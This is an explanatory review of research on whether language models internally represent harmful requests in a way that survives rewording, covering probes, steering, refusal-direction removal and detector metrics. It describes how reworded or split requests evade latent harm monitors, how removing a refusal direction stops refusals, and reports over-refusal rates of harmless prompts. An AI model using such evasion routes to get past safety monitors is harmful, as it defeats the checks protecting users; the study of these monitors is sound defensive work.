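# Harmful Intent as an Abstract Feature in Language Models: Does It Survive Rewording?

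## What the claim says and how it is tested

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help in causing harm. People can word the same harmful request in many ways, so a model that relies on wording will answer some versions and refuse harmless questions that sound similar. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers that models compute while processing a request, looking for a signal of harm that stays the same when the wording changes. Some report finding one, while others find that the signal depends heavily on the words and sentence forms of the prompts used to identify it.

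Someone who wants to kill a neighbour's apple tree might ask a chatbot, "How do I kill my neighbour's apple tree?" They could also make the request without using the word "kill", as in "I want the apple tree next door gone by spring and nobody must know. What works?" or "The people at number 12 adore their apple tree. What would finish it off?" By contrast, "How to kill a Python process" is a question about how to stop a running program written in Python. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes it among 250 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones.

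A filter for the word "kill" groups the first tree request with the Python question and misses the other two tree requests. Sorting by sentence form also fails, because the first tree request and the Python question both open with "how". Sorting by topic groups the three tree requests together, but it also includes a question about felling an old apple tree in one's own garden. To group the requests correctly, a model would have to encode something closer to what the sender asks for, which is damage to something without its owner's consent. A general signal of harm would have to be even more abstract, because it should also appear when someone asks how to forge a signature, which involves neither trees nor killing.

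*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in the model's internal numbers that both predicts the concept and causally affects it. Much of the evidence about harm addresses only whether a structure predicts the concept.

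### Text, intent and context

Whether a request deserves a refusal depends on more than its text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the dependence as

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

Here H is the label, harmful or harmless, T is the text of the request, I is the intent behind it, and C is the context, which includes the sender's role, the target and any authorisation. Schwarz means only that the label depends on all three jointly, and offers no causal model. In the paper's example, from computer security, an analyst takes apart a malicious program during an authorised response to a break-in, and a criminal adapts the same program to attack someone. The two may use much the same technical vocabulary, but the right answers to them are opposite.

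"How do I kill the apple tree at number 12?" is a harmless question from a tree surgeon hired by the owners, and a vandal could send the model exactly the same sentence. The text may contain clues to intent and context, such as "nobody must know", but a sender can leave them out or make them up. When the two senders' sentences are identical, a model cannot judge both correctly from the text alone.

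Schwarz's experiments therefore target "the expressed request, not latent intent". Schwarz labels a request as harmful if it asks for an action that would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm, and dangerous vocabulary alone is not enough. Other studies make a similar choice. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) counts a prompt as harmful if it comes from a collection of harmful prompts. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, defines an "intent family" as one underlying request in several framings, such as polite or urgent.

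None of these set-ups records what a sender wanted, and many of the prompts had no sender in the ordinary sense, because researchers wrote them for testing or had a language model write them. "Harmful intent" in a title therefore usually means "a request for something harmful", which may not match what the person intends. A novelist who asks for a working poison recipe makes a request that counts as harmful without wishing to hurt anyone, while a burglar can ask a harmless question, such as what time a jeweller closes.

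### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, between 28 and 64 in the five models Schwarz examined. Each layer adds to a token's list information from other tokens (the attention step) and the result of further transforming the token's own numbers. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

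In these models, the hidden state at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so it matters where one reads it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use two positions. The first is the last instruction token, which ends the user's request and is the earliest point at which the model has read all of it. The second is the last template token, which ends a short run of formatting tokens that is the same after every request. The model computes the first word of its reply there, so a plan to refuse or to answer should be readable at that position. Some other studies, including Llorente-Saguer's and Schwarz's, combine the hidden states of all the tokens by taking the largest value in each coordinate.

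A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from hidden states. Researchers run labelled prompts through the model, save the hidden states, leave the model itself alone and fit the probe to the saved numbers. The simplest version is the mean-difference direction. One averages the hidden states of the harmful prompts, subtracts the average for the harmless prompts, and scales the result to length 1:

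$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

The score s(x) of a new prompt x measures how far its hidden state h(x) lies along that direction. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, the harmful average is (5, 3), and the harmless average is (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction w is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with hidden state (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The harmful average scores 5.4 and the harmless average 0.4, so the new prompt looks harmful because its score is closer to the harmful average's.

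*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, compared this mean-difference method with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier. Logistic regression can tilt its direction away from the one of interest to cancel out some other property that varies in the data. The mean difference was about as accurate and had more causal influence on what the models wrote.

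Both methods assume that harm corresponds to a linear direction. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the success of probes supports the view that some concepts have such directions, but the stronger view that all concepts do is false for some models. Harm may have such a direction, but this has to be tested experimentally.

Steering uses a direction to change a model's behavior, not just to measure its hidden states. While the model generates a reply, researchers replace a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. They can also subtract the part of h that lies along v. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used these two operations to identify a refusal direction. Removing it stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

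### Measuring how well a probe separates requests

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. For example, if two harmful prompts score 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score 1 and 2.5, there are four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except 2 against 2.5, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

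A working filter needs a threshold, but the AUROC does not show where to set it or how many errors will result. In the example, a threshold that flags neither harmless prompt must be at least 2.5, and it then catches only one of the two harmful prompts. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The same system can score well on AUROC but poorly on this detection rate. Llorente-Saguer tested a publicly available safety classifier with 9 billion parameters that had an AUROC of 0.94 but a detection rate of 30% at 1% false alarms. Even at that false alarm rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

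The result also depends on which harmless prompts set the threshold. Five collections recur in this research:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions, stated directly.
- HarmBench has 200 standard descriptions of harmful behaviour for a model to carry out.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals.
- Alpaca is a large stock of general-purpose instructions, and the usual source of harmless examples.
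- XSTest has the 250 harmless prompts already mentioned, in ten types such as homonyms, figures of speech and questions about history, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by small edits ("kill a person" for "kill a Python process").

A common design trains the probe to distinguish AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides harm. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts mostly don't, so a classifier given only the final punctuation mark separates them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer and Schwarz both strip the punctuation first, but differences in topic, vocabulary and style remain. To test how well wording alone separates the prompts, researchers fit a lexical baseline, a classifier trained only on their words or character strings. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence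 that the hidden states hold anything beyond wording.

Alpaca prompts are easy negatives, harmless prompts that look nothing like the harmful ones. XSTest contains harder negatives. Röttger and colleagues built it to test models' behaviour. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2, running with Meta's original instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to oversensitivity to particular words. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Matched pairs are harder still. Each pairs a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic in similar phrasing, such as a question about killing a neighbour's tree and one about killing a diseased tree of one's own.

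### Five claims and the evidence each needs

A successful probe falls well short of a model that recognises harm in any wording. At least five claims lie along the way:

1. Harm can be read out of the hidden states.
2. The reading survives rewording.
3. The signal differs from the model's decision to refuse.
4. The model uses the signal.
5. Different models share the signal, and the requests of different attackers all trigger it.

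They are only roughly in order from weakest to strongest. For example, a signal could be separate from refusal and still depend on a few trigger words.

To show that harm can be read from a model's hidden states, researchers need a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts it has not seen before. This is a weak test because the text of a request is itself evidence of what it asks for, so a probe can pass if the hidden state retains enough of the text. Researchers also need to rule out a probe so flexible that it could fit any labels. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this, which is to assign the labels at random and fit the probe again. If accuracy on the random labels is close to accuracy on the real ones, the result is weak evidence about the model.

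To test whether the feature survives rewording, researchers fix the probe and its threshold, then give it the same harmful requests in new words, along with harmless requests that resemble them. The harmful requests should score above the threshold and the harmless ones below it. The harmless requests are needed because a probe that flags everything would also flag every reworded harmful request. The probe should also outperform a lexical baseline on the same prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reason that if hidden states encode a stable meaning of harmfulness, a probe's accuracy should not fall sharply on unfamiliar data.

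That inference is sound for the probe but weaker for the model. A probe can rely on punctuation or vocabulary while the model represents harm along some other direction, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded, because the probe did badly" among the conclusions that probing cannot support. The rewordings need checking too. "What would finish off an apple tree?" leaves out the neighbour, so it is no longer clearly a harmful request and a lower score would be correct.

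Separating harm from refusal is awkward because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. On ordinary prompts the two labels nearly coincide, and a probe for one will pass as a probe for the other. Mishra and colleagues describe the score that a probe takes from model m as a mixture:

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

J is a judgement of the request, P is the model's plan to refuse, a and b are their weights, and ε is noise. If the score depends mostly on P, a disguise that stops the model from refusing also lowers the score, so a monitor based on it would miss the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, which are the ones it is needed to catch.

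P depends on many of the same properties of the request as J, so nobody can recover the weights from the scores. The evidence has to come from requests where the model's decision to refuse does not match the harmfulness of the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, and tests whether their hidden states are closer to those of requests with the same harmfulness or those of requests that got the same response. Mishra and colleagues instead compare models that disagree about whether to refuse the same prompt. If two models' scores reflect only a shared judgement of the request, they cannot track each model's own decision.

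To show that a model uses the signal, researchers have to change the signal and see how the model responds. Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* that early work with probes had largely assumed that models use the information probes find. Researchers can test this by steering the model along a harm direction, but if it starts refusing, it may simply be reacting to a push towards refusal. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by appending a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model is to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the answer for a harmful request is a word of agreement rather than a refusal. If steering a harmless request turns "No" into "Certainly", it has changed the model's judgement of the request.

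Such tests need a control, because a large enough push in almost any direction may disturb a model's answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. When the researchers repeated the Llama test with pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none. Removing a direction is also informative, but only if the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

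The last claim covers two kinds of sharing, and each needs its own evidence. For sharing between models, Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models arrive at similar computations, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge. They find less support for the strong form and consider the usual measures of similarity fragile. The hidden states of two models may differ in length, and even when they don't, the same coordinate need not mean the same thing in both. Fitting a probe in each model and finding that both work is not enough, since both probes may have learned the same quirks of AdvBench. A better test is to use ordinary text to learn a translation between the two models' hidden states, carry the harm direction from one model to the other, and check whether it still separates harmful requests from matched harmless ones.

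To test whether the probe works across attackers, researchers can fit it without any examples of a given method of disguise and then try it on that method. Even if it succeeds, this doesn't test it against an attacker who watches the scores and keeps rewriting a request until they drop. Schwarz fixes the test requests in advance and does not claim that the probe is robust against someone who adapts.

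## Why a reworded request might keep a recognisable meaning

An attacker who keeps rewriting a request until a detector's score drops still faces one limit: the model has to understand the final version well enough to give the help the attacker wants. The case for a signal of harm that survives rewording starts from that limit and has six steps:

1. The attacker wants a particular kind of help.
2. A reworded request must still let the model work out what that help is.
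3. The model's hidden states contain what it has worked out.
4. Different phrasings of a request lead to a common format in the hidden states.
5. That format marks the request as harmful, as well as recording its topic and task.
6. A detector can read the mark.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a short version of this argument. It argues that early layers encode the form of the words, middle layers combine their meanings, and late layers determine what the sender wants, so even a disguised request drifts towards the harm direction as it passes through the model. In a check on 500 prompts from a standard collection, the average score of the harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the harmless average stayed near zero. But because the prompts were a random sample, these averages don't show whether disguised requests drift too, or whether the rise comes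 from harm or from the topics that harmful prompts tend to be about.

### What the model has to understand

The first step holds for most people a developer worries about. Someone who wants to kill a neighbour's apple tree needs a method that works on apple trees, so advice on pruning is no use to them. An exception is a user who only wants a company's chatbot to print something offensive and doesn't much care what.

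The second step is also sound, but the model can understand the task without knowing what makes it harmful. A sender can usually leave that information out, for instance by not saying whose tree it is. An attacker can also split a project into several ordinary-looking requests, so that the model never has to work out the whole project.

As for the third step, the model computes every word of its reply from its hidden states, so whatever shapes the reply must pass through them. Experiments are still needed to show whether the model finishes computing what shapes the reply before the reply begins.

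### An experiment with praise and criticism

The cleanest test of whether different phrasings lead to a common format does not involve harm. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied people who show a chatbot something they have made, some wanting praise and others criticism.

Kwon wrote 120 messages, two for each of 60 objects. Both messages in a pair end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before those words differs. In one version the sender is proud of the work and rarely shows it to anyone, and in the other the sender asks for bluntness and wants to hear about the flaws. Kwon phrased each version of that sentence in eight ways, trained a probe on seven pairs of phrasings, and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every pair had been the test pair. The probe used the hidden state at the last template token,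 just before the reply.

A classifier that counts words scored 0.48 on the held-out phrasings, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 36 layers, the probe's accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. With shuffled labels it never exceeded 0.61 at those layers. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. Without that clue, it reached 1.00 only at the deeper layers, as one would expect if the model computes what the sender wants in stages.

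The result held in six models from four families. It also held, at 0.99, in the base versions of two of them, which had learned to predict ordinary text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. So neither model needed instruction or safety training to represent what a sender wants.

Kwon also tested other explanations for the result. The messages asking for criticism contain an instruction and the others do not, so the probe might have detected instructions. When both kinds contained one, the probe still scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in four models, against 0.69 for word counts. In another version, the sender never states the wish, and the model has to infer it from whether the object is a birthday present or is going into a portfolio. There the probe scored 0.87 to 0.95 and word counts 0.65. A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon trained a probe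 on warm messages only and tested it on neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B but 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of what the probe learned in the Llama model was therefore specific to the warm context.

Word counts are a weak baseline for the probe. A word counter treats "flaws", "weaknesses" and "what's wrong with it" as unrelated because they have no words in common. Kwon did not compare the probe with a classifier that accounts for synonyms, which would group them. The experiment shows a format that does not depend on particular words, but it does not show how far that format generalises beyond synonyms.

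A model could have the information without always acting on it. When the sender wanted praise, Qwen2.5-3B withheld feedback in only 65% of its replies, and steering it at layer 30 raised the figure to 98%. Three of the six models had this fault, while the other three respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time without steering.

The steering evidence is weaker than the probing evidence. In a test on 24 messages, pushing Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback in 17 replies and pushing it towards praise produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference from any of 48 random directions of the same strength was 13. When senders explicitly asked for criticism, pushing two Qwen models towards praise also reduced the share of replies containing it from 77–80% to 7–12%.

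It is unclear how far this carries over to harmful requests. The models are small and open, and all but 23 of the messages, which Kwon wrote by hand, come from templates. More important, Kwon's senders have no reason to hide what they want, such as praise, whereas an attacker wants the model to interpret the task correctly without detecting its purpose.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) looks at hidden purposes, though in texts written by models. A model answered questions under a secret instruction to wish the user harm or to wish for friendship, along with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The study then used a base model to measure how probable the answers were under each secret instruction. Given 30 answers at a time, this method separated the two wishes with an AUROC of 0.88. The best classifier that prompted a model for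 a verdict got 0.64. Text can therefore carry traces of a purpose that it doesn't express. But a detector for user requests rarely has 30 samples from the same writer, and people may not leave the traces that an instructed model does.

### When the same task takes a different form

Kwon's phrasings were all sentences that stated or implied a wish. The result is less encouraging when the form of a request changes more. A user can ask a model for capital cities with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city") or with examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:"), and either way the model will answer "Cairo" for Egypt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the two kinds of prompt also produce the same representation of the task inside the model.

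One study looked at attention heads, which move information between tokens within a layer. For each kind of prompt, instructions or examples, it identified the 20 heads whose output did most to make the model perform the task, then added up their average outputs to get a "function vector". Adding this vector to the hidden states of a model that has received neither instructions nor examples makes the model more likely to do the task. With vectors from instructions, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

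If instructions and examples led to the same format, the same attention heads should have appeared for both. Only 7 of the 20 heads were shared in the models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding one. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. They expect this to make it hard to monitor, across all forms of prompt, which task a model has inferred.

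This result means that getting the same answer from a model doesn't prove that it represents the request in the same way. The two kinds of prompt could still reach a common format later in the model, since the outputs of the few heads that both used grew more alike in later layers. Paraphrasing a sentence is also a much smaller change than replacing a list of examples with an instruction.

### Understanding a task without marking it as harmful

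The argument so far has not addressed harm. A model could correctly interpret "I want the apple tree next door gone by spring and nobody must know", represent it exactly as it represents every paraphrase, and still encode only a tree, a deadline and a wish for secrecy. For the argument to work, the common format must also include a feature for harm that a request to forge a signature would share.

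There are reasons to expect a language model to learn a feature for harm. People who write about poisoning or fraud often also write about victims, police and punishment, so a model predicts their next words better if it represents what they condemn. Safety training then rewards the model for distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, but only among the prompts used in training. The model could do this with a general feature for harm or with a collection of narrower features for the topics and phrasings in those prompts.

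The evidence suggests that a model's internal mark of harm, where there is one, is less stable than its understanding of the request. Karne (2026) reports in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that a model's internal reading of harm falls when a request keeps its intent but states it less openly, even though the model still understands and answers the request. The argument needs to rule out this situation. Wang and colleagues found that harmful prompts lay close to harmless rewrites with the same sentence structure on a plot of the main directions of variation in the hidden states. This is weaker evidence, because such a plot can miss a small but real difference.

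If a model has a general feature for harmful intent, detecting it is probably easier than confirming that it is general. A probe in *SafeDepth* (2026) separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, before the model's final behaviour was settled. But a probe that works on familiar phrasings may be detecting a narrower feature, and its score on those phrasings would be no different.

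### What it means for a concept of harm to be shared

The six steps concern a single model. People often make the broader claim that models share a concept of harm with one another or with their users, but "shared" can mean quite different things in this claim.

When several language models represent the same concept, they may have learned it from the same human writing. This is plausible because their training texts overlap heavily, but two models could each learn a concept and use it differently. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes one dictionary of features fitted to four language models at once. Some of its features respond to similar texts in all four. Their effects on the models' outputs are also related, but the agreement is far from perfect. A feature that responds to dangerous requests in two models might therefore lead to refusal in only one of them.

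"Shared" can also mean that two models arrange their hidden states in a similar geometry, but this does not mean they have the same knowledge. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained on two copies of English, each written in its own set of tokens, as if they were two languages. A token and its twin had almost unrelated internal vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A single linear map raised the similarity to 0.56 for tokens not used to fit it. The models had therefore learned much the same layout twice, but this alone did not let knowledge pass from one copy to the other.

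Finally, "shared" can mean that the attacker and the model agree about what is harmful. The vandal may think the tree should be removed because it blocks the light. The argument doesn't need this agreement, because an attacker only has to share the model's language. Agreement does matter when people decide which requests to label as harmful.

### Do models arrange texts in the same way?

The best-known claim about similar geometry comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they proposed that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, text and images are the shadows, and models trained on enough of either should learn the same underlying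 reality.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why different models might develop similar representations. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Third, deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ. The first reason suggests that a model with enough tasks that depend on recognising harm would come to represent harm in a general form. Nobody in this debate has tested that conjecture.

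To compare two models whose hidden states have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, researchers look at which texts each model places close together. For each text, they list its k nearest neighbours in model X (list A) and in model Y (list B) and compute the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all n texts:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{|A_1 \cap B_1|}{k} + \frac{|A_2 \cap B_2|}{k} + \dots + \frac{|A_n \cap B_n|}{k}\right)$$

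Suppose there are 100 texts, k is 3, and one text is "How do I kill my neighbour's apple tree?" In model X, its three nearest neighbours are a question about felling one's own apple tree, one about killing ivy and one about a dispute over a hedge. In model Y, they are the first two and a question about apple pests. Two of the three match, so this text scores 0.67. Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), where n is the number of texts, or about 0.03 here.

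In this example, the two models' neighbours overlap heavily, but every neighbour is a harmless question about gardens, so both models could be grouping texts by topic alone. A high overlap therefore provides no evidence about harm unless the texts include harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and researchers check which requests are close together.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also weakened the hypothesis itself. It showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider hidden states raise the score expected by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the texts in one model, recomputing the score many times and counting only what exceeded the shuffled results. When they compared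 image models with language models, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall geometry, but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall layout.

Papers disagree about how much structure models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also agree on the links that join a whole collection, but agree less once the distances must match too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that this measure of links mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. It adds that the correction for picking the best layers can remove signs of global convergence, which leaves the question open. Distances matter a good deal for harm detection because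 a probe with a fixed threshold depends on how far along a direction a request lies, not just on which requests are its neighbours.

Most of this work compares text with images, where agreement is low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated a comparison on 1,024 captioned pictures and got an overlap of 0.135 for ten neighbours. With 15 million pictures to choose neighbours from, the overlap dropped to 0.008. Agreement between language models is much higher. Koepke and colleagues also compared how six language models ordered the distances between captions of similar pictures, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. If that held for requests, a direction found in one language model might well have a counterpart in another. But captions of similar pictures are very different from requests that differ in whether they would hurt someone.

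Kwon made a first attempt to transfer a direction between models, using a linear map from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's praise-or-criticism direction, once mapped, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to Llama's own. Steering Llama with the mapped direction raised the share of replies that respected a wish for praise from 56% to 100%. However, a random direction raised the share to 69%, and the map predicted Llama's hidden states poorly overall. Kwon fitted the map to messages from the same experiment rather than to ordinary text, and calls the result exploratory.

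*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that safety failures carry over more between models that represent harmless prompts similarly. This is evidence that the models share weaknesses, but not that they share a concept of harm.

### Do people agree on what is harmful?

A detector learns from labels assigned by people or by models imitating people. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (greatest potential harm). A language model had written the prompts at graded levels of harm, and the researchers picked mostly from the middle of that range, so people disagreed more about these prompts than they would about requests in general.

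Average ratings followed the intended levels reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' characteristics explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of them. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Ratings therefore depended far more on the content of a request than on who was judging it, but people did not share a single judgement near the boundary that a model could have learned.

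Rewording may also affect how people rate a request. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found three pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms ratings that asked for the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Three pairs are very few, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts' equivalence themselves. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so some of the gap may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of rewording.

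The more consistent half of the raters, though, gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, so whether a borderline request counts as harmful can depend on whose ratings the researchers keep.

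## Reading harmfulness from a model's hidden states

Most studies test harm probes on requests that almost anyone would call harmful, such as those in AdvBench, and avoid borderline ones. Very simple probes work well on these clear cases. Llorente-Saguer ran the broadest test, on 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), each in a base, an instruction-tuned and an "abliterated" version. The instruction-tuned version has learned to refuse harmful requests, and the abliterated version is the same model with its weights edited to remove the refusal direction.

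Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction in each model as follows:

1. Strip the final punctuation from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, and run them through the model.
2. At each layer, pool the hidden states of a prompt's tokens by keeping the largest value in each coordinate.
3. Compute the mean-difference direction at each layer, and keep the layer where it best separates another 50 AdvBench prompts from another 50 Alpaca prompts.
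4. Turn that direction in small steps so that more harmful prompts score above harmless ones.

The last step needs a substitute for the AUROC, which changes in jumps and so doesn't show which way to turn the direction. Llorente-Saguer maximised a smooth version:

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j} g\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x_i is the pooled hidden state of one of the n₊ harmful prompts, and x_j is the pooled hidden state of one of the n₋ harmless prompts. A pair contributes 0.88 if the harmful prompt scores 2 points higher than the harmless one, and 0.12 if it scores 2 points lower.

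On 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts not used to fit the probe, the average AUROC was 0.982, and no model fell below 0.970. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 79.7% of the harmful prompts. A random direction reached AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74 and never caught more than 8%. Within each family, the probe's AUROCs for the three versions of the model differed by at most 0.013. Hidden states therefore separate these prompts even without safety training, and they still do after the refusal direction is removed. Llorente-Saguer also tested larger Qwen3.5 models, up to 9 billion parameters, and found AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

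The direction also transferred to collections that Llorente-Saguer had not used to fit it. The average AUROC was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench against Alpaca, and 0.979 and 0.975 against the harmless half of XSTest. The higher scores against XSTest are surprising because its harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones. Sentence form could have helped the probe, since XSTest consists mostly of questions and the three harmful collections mostly of commands. Llorente-Saguer did not run a lexical baseline, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from wording.

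XSTest's harmful prompts make a fairer comparison because they share the form of its harmless ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on part of XSTest and tested them on the rest. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.997 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.998 in Aya-Expanse-8B, while prompt length alone gave 0.534, close to chance. A probe can therefore detect harmful English prompts even when harmless ones look like them, at least if it was trained on similar examples.

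### Why similar AUROCs can hide different detection rates

Llorente-Saguer's fourth step raised the average AUROC only from 0.975 to 0.982, but raised the detection rate from 70.6% to 79.7%. A comparison with other detectors on the same prompts shows the same pattern. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are separate language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, while Latent Guard is another probe.

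| Detector | Parameters | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | reads the model itself | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | reads the model itself | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The AUROC counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt equally, whereas the detection rate depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Suppose that, of 100 harmless prompts, 98 score below all 100 harmful prompts, and the other two each score above 70 of the harmful prompts. Only 140 of the 10,000 pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.986. But a filter that may flag only one harmless prompt needs a threshold above at least one of those two, so it catches only 30 harmful prompts.

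In Llorente-Saguer's test, 1% of the harmless prompts is seven or eight prompts, so the detection rates are imprecise. For one model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 84%. The rates also depend heavily on which harmless prompts the test includes. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every comparison.

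The probe's advantage over WildGuard is therefore speed, not accuracy. A separate classifier took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt, while the probe added about 4 milliseconds to the model's normal processing.

### Two directions in the same layer

A further experiment by Llorente-Saguer makes it doubtful that each model has a single harm direction for the probe to find. Using the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer formatted the prompts as chat messages and fitted two directions, one from pooled hidden states, as before, and one from the last template token alone. Within the same layer, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart.

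Two directions are 0 degrees apart if they are identical and 90 degrees apart if they are unrelated. An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.29, so moving one unit along either direction moves the hidden state 0.29 units along the other. This overlap is small but probably not due to chance, because the models' hidden states have between 896 and 2,048 coordinates, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 or 0.03.

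Both directions nevertheless separate harmful from harmless prompts well. Even when Llorente-Saguer applied each direction to the hidden states used to fit the other, the AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to about 0.99. Two different directions can both work because harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways at once. Similarly, ripe apples differ from unripe ones in both colour and softness, so either property can be used to sort them.

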